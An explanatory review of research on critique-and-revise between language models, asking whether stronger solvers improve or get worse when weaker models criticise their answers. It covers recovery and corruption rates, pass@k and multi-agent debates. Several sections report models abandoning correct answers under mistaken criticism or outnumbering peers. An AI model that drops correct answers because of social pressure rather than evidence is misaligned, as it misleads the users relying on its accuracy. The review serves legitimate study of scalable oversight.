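# Whether stronger language models accept or discount critiques from weaker critics

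## What happens when one language model criticises another's answer?

In critique-and-revise, one language model, the solver, answers a task, and a second, the critic, reads the task and the answer and comments on what is wrong. The solver then reads the comment and writes a final answer, which may be the same as its first. Copies of a single model can play both roles, and much of the research has used this setup, called self-correction. In other cases the critic is weaker than the solver, which means that it gets fewer answers right when it works alone on the same tasks or, where nobody measured that, that it is the smaller model of the same family.

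*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers improved them across general tasks. Correction did work when reliable feedback came from an outside source. A weaker critic is an outside source, but its feedback may not be reliable, and the stronger model has no easy way to know whether it is.

### One exchange, step by step

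Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, reduce the exchange to three model calls. The solver S answers the task x, giving a = S(x). The critic K then critiques that answer, giving c = K(x, a), and the solver uses the critique to produce a revised answer, r = S(x, a, c). Nothing in the third call marks the critique as right or wrong, so the solver has to judge that itself.

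*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI study of model-written critiques, includes the addition of six-digit numbers among its test tasks. In one example, the solver adds 505,579 and 900,050 and answers 1,505,629. The critic replies that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. This critique is valid because it points to a real fault, and the solver can check it easily. The hundred-thousands column holds 5 and 9, and nothing carries into it, so it gives 4 with 1 to carry. The revised answer, 1,405,629, is correct.

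Now suppose the solver had first written the correct total, 1,405,629, and the critic had objected that it dropped a carry and that the 4 should be a 5. This critique is mistaken, but it is as specific and as confidently worded as the valid one. A solver that redoes the column will keep its answer, while one that accepts the critique without checking will change it to 1,505,629. A critique of a wrong answer can also be mistaken. If the critic had objected to the last digit of 1,505,629, the solver might have replaced one wrong total with another, or it might have found the real error while rechecking.

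A model may correct its answer after a critique simply because it got a second look. Saunders and colleagues therefore distinguished revising with a critique from revising without one, which they called direct refinement. Without direct refinement as a control, experimenters can't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of a second attempt.

### Why a weaker model might catch a stronger one's mistakes

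The case for weak critics rests on the idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues write that "[r]ecognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." Another of their tasks, 3-SAT, illustrates this. The solver must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a long formula holds. Finding such an assignment can take a great deal of search, but a much less capable reader can show that a proposed one fails by going down the list of clauses until one is broken. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation as a further example, since multiplying two primes to check a result is trivial compared with discovering them.

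Jin and colleagues ask even less of the critic, which in their account need not solve the task or locate the error. A remark that a condition is missing, or that a boundary case should be checked, may be enough to make the solver use knowledge it already has. They add an important condition, that the critique must not mislead, but a critic that cannot do the task will often be unable to tell whether its own remark is misleading.

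Judging a given answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that the reverse can hold when a question has many acceptable answers. For example, it is easy to write down two structurally different graphs by giving them different numbers of edges, but deciding whether two given graphs differ in structure can be much harder.

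The more serious problem for weak critics is that a stronger solver's mistakes are harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues had 14 open models, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As the solvers grew stronger, the checkers caught a smaller share of their errors. Models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at checking answers, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. A weak critic of a strong model therefore has fewer easy errors to find and tends to be worse at finding the hard ones.

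Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, show how far this can go. Mathematically trained annotators graded 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems, and 29 models then tried to grade the same steps. On balanced accuracy, which averages the score on correct steps with the score on incorrect ones so that coin-flipping earns 50%, GPT-5 reached 86.5% and Llama 3.3 70B reached 54.3%. The weaker checkers failed in a particular way: they passed nearly every step. A critic with that habit does little damage, since it rarely objects to anything, but it is also nearly useless. (Both studies collected verdicts on answers rather than written critiques, so they bear on whether a weak model can notice a fault, and only indirectly on whether it can describe one usefully.)

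One reason people care about the answer is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that produce proofs, programs or plans their supervisors could not have produced. Saunders and colleagues showed model-written critiques to human evaluators, who then found about 50% more flaws in summaries. Critique-and-revise instead sends the critique back to the solver, the model that wrote the answer. If this works with a weak critic, a supervisor can be useful without being able to do the task or grade it. But it can fail if the solver dismisses good objections or accepts bad ones.

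The other reason is that running a large model through a long task is expensive, and having a small model check its work adds little to the cost. Zhou and colleagues warn that developers may be wasting resources when they use a frontier model as the checker by default. They found situations, including some with strong solvers, in which Qwen2.5-7B did as well as GPT-4o, but neither helped much in those situations.

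### Four outcomes and one formula

On any task with a definite right answer, an exchange can end in four ways.

| | Right after the exchange | Wrong after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | stays right | right to wrong (corruption) |
| **Wrong at first** | wrong to right (recovery) | stays wrong |

Two rates summarise the table. The recovery rate W is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right. The corruption rate Q is the share of initially right answers that end up wrong. Let A be the solver's initial accuracy. After the exchange, the right answers consist of those that were right and survived, A(1 − Q), plus those that were wrong and recovered, (1 − A)W. Subtracting the A that the solver had to begin with leaves

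change in accuracy = (1 − A)W − AQ.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent relation for self-correction, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) extends it to any step in which a model may replace an existing answer. The relation is true by definition on the tasks where the rates were measured, but its consequences are easy to miss.

An exchange that recovers 25% of wrong answers and corrupts 5% of right ones looks good, because its recovery rate is five times its corruption rate.

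| Initial accuracy A | Gained, (1 − A)W | Lost, AQ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 2.5 points | +10 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 4 points | +1 point |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 4.5 points | −2 points |

The solver's behaviour is the same in every row. What changes is the supply of answers on which each rate can act: at 90% accuracy there are nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair. Setting gains equal to losses gives the break-even condition

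W/Q = A/(1 − A).

An exchange improves accuracy only if the ratio of the recovery rate (W, the share of wrong answers corrected) to the corruption rate (Q, the share of right answers made wrong) exceeds the initial ratio of right to wrong answers. If W is 25% and Q is 5%, the first ratio is 5, so the exchange helps only when initial accuracy is below about 83%. The required ratio is 3 for a solver with 75% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. Reitich notes that at 95%, even perfect recovery cannot make up for a corruption rate above one in 19. Willingness to revise can therefore help a weak solver and harm a strong one. This makes it harder for weak critics to help, because a solver stronger than its critic is likely to be fairly accurate already.

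Measured results follow the formula. Yang and colleagues gave several models questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and then asked them again. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers but changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model, changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers and had many more to correct, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. At Llama's starting accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo's two rates would have produced a gain of nearly 5 points.

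The last calculation varies accuracy but holds the rates fixed, and in real models the rates may change too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that the most accurate of three models, a DeepSeek model at 94%, corrected only 16.7% of its own errors, against 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. One plausible explanation is that the errors a strong model still makes are harder to correct, in which case the formula with fixed rates makes strong solvers look better than they are. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. In the GSM8K test by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3 70B started at 90.7% and still corrected 48.1% of its errors, slightly more than the smaller Llama 3 model.

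Repeating the exchange does not solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same relation over many rounds, assuming that both rates stay constant. Accuracy then moves towards W/(W + Q), which is the same 83% for the rates in the worked example. It therefore rises for a solver that starts at 50% but falls for one that starts at 90%.

Results are usually reported as accuracy before and after review, which is rather uninformative because it doesn't separate the answers a model repaired from those it spoiled. Reitich cites a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. GPT-4 may have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. Reporting only the repairs is no better. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective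 Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), some methods with high self-correction rates finished with lower accuracy than methods that corrected less.

W and Q do not separate the quality of the critiques from the solver's acceptance of them. A low corruption rate may mean that the critic seldom objects to right answers, or that the solver ignores it when it does, and distinguishing the two requires a more detailed formula. Both rates also depend on the particular pair of models, the tasks, the prompts, and whether the critic has been trained to critique.

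### Critiques, pushback, rival answers and scores

Researchers have studied how models respond to at least four kinds of feedback, and a model that handles one kind well may handle another badly.

A critique makes a claim about the answer, such as that a digit is wrong or a step does not follow. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) prints a critic prompt that tells the critic to list demonstrable errors of fact or logic, or else write "No errors found", and forbids it to produce a new answer. Some experiments are less strict. In the addition example, the critique supplied the correct digit, and with it most of the correct answer.

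Bare pushback, such as "are you sure?", makes no claim about the task but can still change many answers. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B three generic prompts for its second attempt on GSM8K and two other question sets. None of the prompts indicated where an error lay. When the prompt only repeated the question, the model changed 9.1% of its right answers to wrong ones on average and corrected 29.3% of its wrong ones. A prompt that urged it to look for errors raised those figures to 32.2% and 48.7%, and a prompt that stressed confidence lowered them to 3.8% and 14.6%. Researchers can use such pushback to measure receptiveness, meaning how readily a solver revises. They can't use it to measure selectivity, which is how much more often a solver accepts valid critiques than mistaken ones, because a message that makes no claim is neither valid nor mistaken.

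In debates between models, the solver usually sees a peer's rival answer, which it can copy. It can therefore improve without assessing any criticism, by adopting the better of two solutions, or get worse by adopting the worse one. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve them again. Alone, Llama scored 83.8% and Mistral 34.6%. After seeing the weaker model's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 errors but lost 114 of its 419 right answers, and its score fell to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral lost 10 right answers, corrected 263 wrong ones and reached 85.2%. The result matters to anyone hoping to use weak models to help strong ones, but the experiment did not test criticism, because each model saw only the other's solution, with no comment on its own.

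A companion test by Reitich shows why a second-pass control is useful. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs, all of which had passed their tests. In the control, with nothing added to the prompt, it broke 28 of them. With helper material from Mistral added, it broke 100. The added material therefore accounts for 72 of the broken programs, and asking for a revision accounts for the other 28.

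A score or verdict ("3 out of 10", "incorrect") indicates that something is wrong but not what. As Reitich points out, when a model only judges an answer and no solver revises it, one can count false alarms and misses but not recoveries or corruptions. A correct verdict is also poor evidence of a good critique. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people assess critiques from an older benchmark that graded critics by their verdicts. In 26% of cases the verdict was right but the critique was poor, and in a further 14.6% the critique was good but the verdict was wrong. *RealCritic* instead grades a critique by the corrected solution that follows from it. The critic writes that correction itself, so a high mark may owe as much to its problem-solving as to its criticism, despite checks against models that skip the critique and solve the problem afresh.

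## Does criticism from a weaker model improve a stronger model's answers?

Criticism from a weaker model sometimes improves a stronger model's answers, but much of the measured improvement may come from the stronger model making a second attempt, regardless of what the critic wrote. The gain also varies widely between tasks.

The early evidence was about how well models judge answers, not whether their criticism improves them. In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) collected eight models' answers to questions from 15 datasets and asked 17 models, from Phi-2 to GPT-4, to identify the wrong ones. Stronger models judged better overall, and weaker models' answers were easier to judge. But some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model did, and a few did better, which was encouraging for the idea of using weak critics.

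Lin and colleagues concluded that weaker models could sometimes correct a stronger model's outputs better than the stronger model could. But they compared only right-or-wrong verdicts and did not have a stronger model revise its answers after reading a weaker model's critique.

### Small critics for Phi-4 and Qwen3

Jin and colleagues ran the whole exchange between critic and solver, using critics that they prompted but did not train to criticise. They later used helpful critiques to train the solver, but neither model changed during these tests. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised Phi-4 (14 billion) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and IFEval, a set of writing instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum length. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American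 mathematics competition. The Qwen critic was clearly the weaker problem-solver, since it got 40% of the AIME problems right alone, against 71.67% for the solver. There is no such figure for Phi-4-mini, so it counts as weaker because of its size.

The experiment used up to 16 independent chains per question, each consisting of an answer, a critique and a revision. In the baseline, the same solver answered each question from scratch up to 16 times, without a critic.

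| Test | One try, solver alone | One try, weak critic | 16 tries, solver alone | 16 tries, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51% | 51.99% | 83.84% | 90.40% |
| IFEval | 61.61% | 72.11% | 77.82% | 90.76% |
| AIME | 71.67% | 75.00% | 86.67% | 90.00% |

With one try, the gain on IFEval is large, at 10.5 points. The other one-try gains are small, about three questions on GPQA and two problems on AIME. On AIME the critic made no difference with two or four tries. Jin and colleagues give no error bars, and a difference of two problems in 60 could easily be luck.

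They don't report recovery and corruption rates either, although they must have recorded both kinds of change, since they later sorted critiques by them.

### Why sixteen tries flatter the critic

The 16-try scores use a measure called pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k final answers is right. If a solver has probability p of answering a particular question correctly, and its tries are independent, then

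pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A solver can raise its pass@16 score by varying its answers as well as by becoming more reliable. A solver that always gets the same half of the questions right and always fails the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@16. A solver with an even chance on every question also scores 50% on pass@1, but it scores above 99.99% on pass@16. A critique that only makes the solver's answers more varied can therefore raise pass@16 without making any single answer more reliable.

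The problem is worst on multiple-choice questions. Random guessing among four options would score 25% on pass@1 and 99% on pass@16, because the chance of missing 16 times in a row is 0.75^16, or about 1%. Phi-4's pass@16 on GPQA rose from 83.84% to 90.40% with criticism, which is still below the score for random guessing. The rise may only mean that Phi-4 spread its answers over more of the options, and its pass@1 score, which hardly moved, is consistent with that. Luck matters much less on IFEval and AIME, where a blind guess is rarely right.

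Pass@k also hides corruption, because a question still counts as solved if the solver abandons a right answer in ten chains and keeps it in one. Scoring this way is reasonable when an external check, such as a test suite for a program, can identify the right answer. Pass@1 is more relevant for a user who has no such check and gets only one answer.

A chain with a critic calls the solver twice, once to answer and once to revise, while the baseline calls it once per try. Jin and colleagues argue that criticism helps more than extra sampling would. A stricter test of that claim gives both methods the same number of solver calls, and their published scores are enough to make that comparison. In the table below, each cell gives the solver alone first and the solver with a weak critic second.

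| Solver calls | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.12% / 51.99% | 67.99% / 72.11% | 81.67% / 75.00% |
| 4 | 74.75% / 66.67% | 72.33% / 79.71% | 81.67% / 81.67% |
| 8 | 81.31% / 77.27% | 75.53% / 84.64% | 83.33% / 81.67% |
| 16 | 83.84% / 86.36% | 77.82% / 88.05% | 86.67% / 85.00% |

On IFEval, the solver with a critic beats the solver alone at every budget. On GPQA it does so only at 16 calls, and on AIME it never does. The comparison somewhat favors the solver alone, which gets twice as many final answers and is scored on the best of them under pass@k. Even so, IFEval is the only one of the three tests in which weak criticism clearly beat more sampling.

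### Good critiques and bad ones

If criticism helps because of its content, better critiques should help more. To test this, Jin and colleagues chose one critique per question from the Phi-4 chains and gave it to the solver alongside each of its first answers, including answers that the critique did not address. The "best" critique came from a chain in which the solver had gone from a wrong answer to a right one. The "worst" came from a chain in which it had gone from right to wrong, and a "random" critique could come from any chain. (Sometimes no chain had made the required change, and they don't specify what they used then.)

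On GPQA, Phi-4's score depended on which critiques it received. With 16 tries, it scored 92.42% with the best critiques, 87.37% with random ones and 83.33% with the worst, which was one question below its 83.84% with no critique. With four tries, the worst critiques did more harm, lowering the score from 74.75% without criticism to 68.18%, a loss of 13 questions. Random critiques also lowered it, to 72.22%. So a weak model's criticism can leave a stronger solver worse off than no criticism, at least when someone with the answer key picks out the harmful critiques.

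On IFEval, by contrast, Phi-4 improved even with the worst critiques, which were deliberately chosen because they had preceded a failure. It reached 87.99% with 16 tries, compared with 77.82% alone. That is a gain of 10.2 points, compared with 12.9 points from ordinary weak criticism.

Even the remaining difference between good and bad critiques on IFEval may not be real. With only one chain, there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, random and worst conditions should score the same. They nearly do on GPQA, but on IFEval they range from 68.29% for the worst to 73.81% for the best. Jin and colleagues do not explain this 5.5-point gap, which is wider than the gap between best and worst at any larger number of chains. Whether it came from chance or some difference in procedure, the same cause could have produced the other gaps.

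The labels also describe what the solver did after reading a critique, which is an imperfect measure of the critique's quality because a solver can go wrong after a sound objection or recover after a useless one. Every chain for a question received the same critique, so the revised answers probably varied less, which by itself would lower pass@k. This may partly explain why random critiques did worse than critiques written for the answer being revised.

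Phi-4 seems to have gained on IFEval mostly from going over its work again, but Jin and colleagues' results can't confirm this because they never had the solver revise without a critique. A second look can be enough to notice, for example, that an answer has 250 words when the instructions asked for 300. The worst critiques are a poor substitute for that control, because a critique that preceded a failure in one chain may still contain a useful reminder for the others.

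### How much a second pass can do by itself

Criticism from a weaker model improves a stronger model's answers quite a lot on some tasks. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) had a stronger model review and improve a weaker model's draft. They separated three possible sources of improvement by changing what the stronger model saw. In one condition, it saw only the question. In another, it acted as reviewer but received an empty placeholder instead of the draft, either a few generic sentences and an arbitrary option letter or a program stub that did nothing. In the full condition, it saw the real draft.

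On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,054 competitive programming problems, the stronger models did better when reviewing an empty stub than when answering directly, by 25.9 points for GPT-5-mini and 42.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The stub held no information about how to solve the problem. Ning and colleagues suggest that it turned the task into a repair task, which made the model more likely to return a complete program that handled input and output properly.

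On GPQA Diamond, neither the empty placeholder (−1.5 and +0.5 points) nor the content of the real draft changed scores much. GPT-5-mini scored 79.3% with a draft from Gemini Flash Lite and 76.3% without it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% with a draft from GPT-4o-mini and 89.9% without it, so it would have done as well, and cost less to run, without the weaker model's draft.

This matches the pattern in Phi-4's one-try scores, with hardly any gain on GPQA and a large gain on a task where the form of the output counts. It makes the second-pass explanation for IFEval more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the models and tasks differ and the weaker model supplied a draft rather than a critique.

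The weak drafts also did some harm on LiveCodeBench, where both stronger models scored significantly lower with the real draft than with the empty stub. For GPT-5-mini, the loss grew as the problems got harder. Ning and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the reviewer keeps parts of the draft, such as a fragile way of reading input, when it could have written something sounder from scratch. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024, when GPT-4 answered 74.3% of their questions correctly from scratch but only 70.0% when it had to criticise and correct a supplied answer. It is less clear whether a weak critique can anchor a solver in the same way, though one that proposes a specific fix is close to being a draft.

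### Weak critics against an unguided retry

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, included the missing control. They took 13 open models, from 1 to 120 billion parameters, and paired every model as solver with every model as critic (the paper calls them student and teacher). After each wrong answer, the critic named the most important mistake without giving away the solution, and the solver tried again, up to ten attempts in all. In the control, the solver received only an instruction to revise and correct its previous solution.

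Across the four test sets, retrying without guidance produced between 43% and 56% of the gain achieved with the best available critic for each solver. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, unguided retries added 20.7 points on average, compared with 36.9 points with the best critic.

But the best critic was often weaker than the solver, at least by first-try accuracy, and still beat the control. The table shows the cases with the two strongest solvers on mathematics and on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. Brackets show approximate first-try accuracies, and the last three columns give accuracy after up to ten attempts.

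| Test | Solver | Best critic | Unguided retry | Self-criticism | Weaker critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | Gemma 4 31B (43%) | Qwen3.5-9B (10%) | 66.0% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Omni-MATH | GPT-OSS-120B (55%) | Gemma 4 26B (24%) | 67.8% | 61.5% | 69.7% |
| Codeforces | Gemma 4 31B (58%) | Qwen3.5-9B (36%) | 84.2% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| Codeforces | GPT-OSS-120B (68%) | Gemma 4 26B (34%) | 77.5% | 82.4% | 86.5% |

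This is better evidence for weak critics than the Phi-4 and Qwen3 results, because the comparison already accounts for the second attempt. It also fits a broader pattern in Cupiał and colleagues' comparisons of two critics for the same solver, where the critic with the lower first-try accuracy did better in roughly 30% to 41% of cases, depending on the test. If problem-solving skill were unrelated to usefulness as a critic, the figure would be about 50%.

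There are reasons to discount the table somewhat. Cupiał and colleagues picked the best of 13 critics after seeing the results, which favours critics that got lucky. For GPT-OSS-120B on Omni-MATH, the margin over the control was 1.9 points, or only about ten of 512 problems. On Codeforces the critic also saw which tests the program had failed, so some of its benefit may have come from passing on that information. First-try accuracy may also understate some critics' ability. Qwen3.5-9B solved about 10% of the Omni-MATH problems at first but 63% after criticising its own work over several attempts, so it was probably better at mathematics than its first answers showed.

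The largest caveat is that an automatic checker, not the critic, decided whether each answer was right, and the exchange stopped as soon as one was. The critic therefore saw only wrong answers. This made the corruption rate zero by design, so no exchange could take a solver below its first-try accuracy. Without a checker, a weak critic would first have to tell right answers from wrong ones, which weak models do badly on strong models' work.

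Even under these favourable conditions, criticism could be worse than none. GPT-OSS-120B reached 67.8% on Omni-MATH when it retried without guidance but only 61.5% when it read its own critiques. Because the model was critiquing itself, the result is not direct evidence about weaker critics, but it shows that commenting on a wrong answer can make it harder for a model to fix.

### Solvers with few mistakes left

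In *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, a 2025 workshop paper, Pan, Phang and colleagues independently varied the strength of three models: one that wrote a program, one that gave feedback on it and one that revised it. They were interested in weak feedback for strong models as a route to scalable oversight. In some cases, feedback from weaker models worked as well as feedback from stronger ones.

That finding is encouraging, but it only compares one critic with another. Weak and strong feedback would also do equally well if most of the improvement came from giving the model a second attempt.

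Pan and colleagues found that revising programs after feedback from a weak critic consistently improved results on the two harder test sets, APPS and DS-1000. On the third, MBPP, feedback mainly helped when a weaker model had written the program. MBPP consists mostly of basic Python exercises, so strong models probably had little left to correct.

The favourable results may not extend to stronger solvers. Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B started with 50% to 72% of their answers right, and at that accuracy criticism breaks even when the recovery rate is only 1 to 2.5 times the corruption rate. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Cupiał and colleagues tested a frontier model as the solver, and Cupiał and colleagues list closed-source systems among the cases to which their conclusions may not apply. Ordinary weak criticism never lowered the one-try score in the Phi-4 and Qwen3 tests, but with a solver that is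 nearly always right, the result would depend much more on how often it gives up a correct answer.

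## How often do stronger models give up correct answers because of mistaken criticism?

Stronger models sometimes give up correct answers after seeing weaker models' responses. In Reitich's arithmetic test, Llama 3.2 gave up 27% of its correct answers after seeing a weaker model's solutions. Most experiments don't separate mistaken criticism from other causes, so it is harder to say how often such criticism is the reason.

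A solver might replace a correct answer because the critic's argument persuades it, or because it defers to several models that disagree with it. The prompt may also ask for an updated answer, which suggests that the first one was wrong. Or the solver may be unsure, so a second attempt sometimes gives a different answer regardless of what the critic wrote. Only persuasion is a response to the content of the criticism, so researchers have to rule out the other three causes before attributing the change to the critic's argument.

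Most of the evidence comes from debates, in which each model reads its peers' answers and reasoning, rather than a critique, before answering again. When its peers are wrong, a model that answered correctly must decide whether to keep its answer, much as it would after mistaken criticism.

### Debates between stronger and weaker models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model on every test and Mistral the weakest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%. The other tests were GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each group answered 100 questions per test, debated for two rounds, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. The table shows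 the accuracy of the group's majority vote before and after debate for eight of the ten groups.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
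| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Across all ten groups, debate lowered accuracy every time on CommonsenseQA, seven times on MMLU and four times on GSM8K.

The clearest case of a stronger majority doing worse is the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on each of the three tests. But three Llamas debating among themselves also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points, so about half of the mixed group's loss seems unrelated to Mistral, the weaker model. The extra loss is uncertain because it is about the size of the statistical error on each test, although the mixed group lost more on all three.

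GPT-4o-mini held up better. Two copies of it lost at most 2.2 points when they debated with one Mistral, which is within the margin of error. When one GPT-4o-mini debated with two Mistrals, the group scored 58.8% on MMLU, compared with 82.6% for GPT-4o-mini alone. Most of that gap existed before the debate. The group's initial vote was already 16.8 points below GPT-4o-mini's own score because the two Mistrals could outvote it, and debate lowered the group's score by another 7 points.

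Group scores also don't show which model changed its answer. Wynn and colleagues therefore followed individual agents between rounds, and found that more of them moved from right to wrong than from wrong to right. GPT-4o-mini starts with almost five right answers for every wrong one on MMLU, so this could happen even if it corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than it abandoned of its right ones.

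Agents were most likely to give up a correct answer when neither peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence, and it may be, but the difficulty of the questions could also explain it. Questions that both peers get wrong are likely to be hard, and a model is probably less sure of its answers to hard questions, so it might have changed many of them on a second attempt without seeing any disagreement.

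The experiment doesn't show how often mistaken criticism caused models to give up correct answers, because it never had them revise without seeing other agents' answers. The debate prompt also told them to treat the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice" and asked for an updated answer. Persuasion, being outnumbered, the request for an updated answer and chance could all have contributed to the changes.

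In a further test, Wynn and colleagues told the models to maximise their payoff, which was a fixed amount for each correct answer. The idea came from research showing that people give less partisan answers to factual questions when they are paid for accuracy. The payoff did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers that the models gave up, and in many cases they gave up more. The new prompt still asked for an updated answer, so the test does not show whether that request was part of the problem.

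### Two wrong objectors against one correct model

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had panels of three small models judge whether a student's answer was correct. Each judge saw the question, the student's answer and a reference answer, and gave a verdict. If all three agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise, each judge read the others' verdicts and reasoning, looked for errors in them and in its own, and gave a new verdict. This repeated until the judges agreed. If they still disagreed after five such rounds, the majority verdict was final.

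The best mixed panel run with the standard limit on response length scored 84.52%, which was worse than two of its three members scored alone. Qwen3-4B scored 87.81%, Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.96%, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 76.89%. Over 64,824 judgements, the panel made about 2,100 more mistakes than Qwen3-4B alone.

The 3.29-point difference is not the rate at which Qwen3-4B gave up correct verdicts, because the two weaker models on the panel could outvote it even if it never changed its verdict. Separating the effect of outvoting from that of changed verdicts would require knowing how the same panel would have voted without a debate, which Laddha and colleagues do not report.

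In a panel of three copies of Qwen3-4B, incorrect peers swayed a correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases where the copies disagreed at first. That rate is high, but it applies only to disputed verdicts, and the incorrect peers were as strong as the copy they swayed. The panel as a whole scored 87.04%, only 0.77 points below a single copy.

According to Laddha and colleagues, asking for criticism makes a correct judge less confident in its verdict when it faces two opposing arguments. The debate format probably makes this worse, because on a yes-or-no question, two judges who disagree with a third must agree with each other. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had picked the same answer out of ten, but it may look like independent confirmation.

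A correct judge that rarely gives way in any one round can still give way often over several rounds, because each time it holds its answer, it must defend it again in the next round. Suppose it has a 9% chance of conceding in each round and its two objectors never change their verdicts. By the end of the fifth round, it will have conceded in about 38% of cases (1 − 0.91^5), even if the objectors' arguments never improve.

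Some of the changes in the panel of copies may be due to chance, because the copies ran at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is). The mixed panels ran at temperature zero, which removes most of that randomness but not the pressure of being outnumbered or the instruction to look for errors.

A model may also give up a correct answer partly because its peers' incorrect arguments are longer. In debates among copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) found that one trained version changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse (7.5 to 5.8) on a set of maths problems. Wrong solutions were consistently longer than right ones. The paper suggests that long, incorrect reasoning can dominate the text that all the debaters read and lead them to the same mistake.

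### What it means to overturn a wrong consensus

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) seems to show that stronger models resist bad arguments better. The models debated logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Gemini 2.5 Flash overturned a wrong consensus in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams.

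These percentages aren't comparable to the 35% to 40% for the copies of Qwen3-4B, which measures how often correct models gave in to wrong ones. Wu and colleagues measured how often models that were wrong, along with most of their team, went on to reach the right answer. Their percentages therefore don't show how often a model gives up a right answer, and a higher number is better.

Wu and colleagues found that models that started a round in a correct majority were still correct afterwards more than 97% of the time. But each of these models had at least one other model agreeing with it. A solver facing mistaken critics is more like a correct model in the minority, and for that case the paper reports only that models kept correct minority positions more readily than they corrected wrong ones.

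In their regression analysis, having the strong model start in the minority had no detectable effect on final accuracy, after adjusting for initial accuracy and other factors. This is weak evidence that strong models don't regularly give up correct answers in that position, since doing so might lower accuracy. But the variable also covers cases in which the strong model was wrong, and those could hide any loss of accuracy.

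Debate raised the average agent's accuracy from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters, and from 22.7% to 44.9% on those with eight. Low starting accuracy is one likely reason for the contrast with the GPT, Llama and Mistral debates. When agents start at 35.3%, an exchange leaves accuracy unchanged if the recovery rate is a little over half the corruption rate, and any higher recovery rate improves it. The puzzles are also easy to check, since a proposed set of roles either fits all the statements or contradicts at least one.

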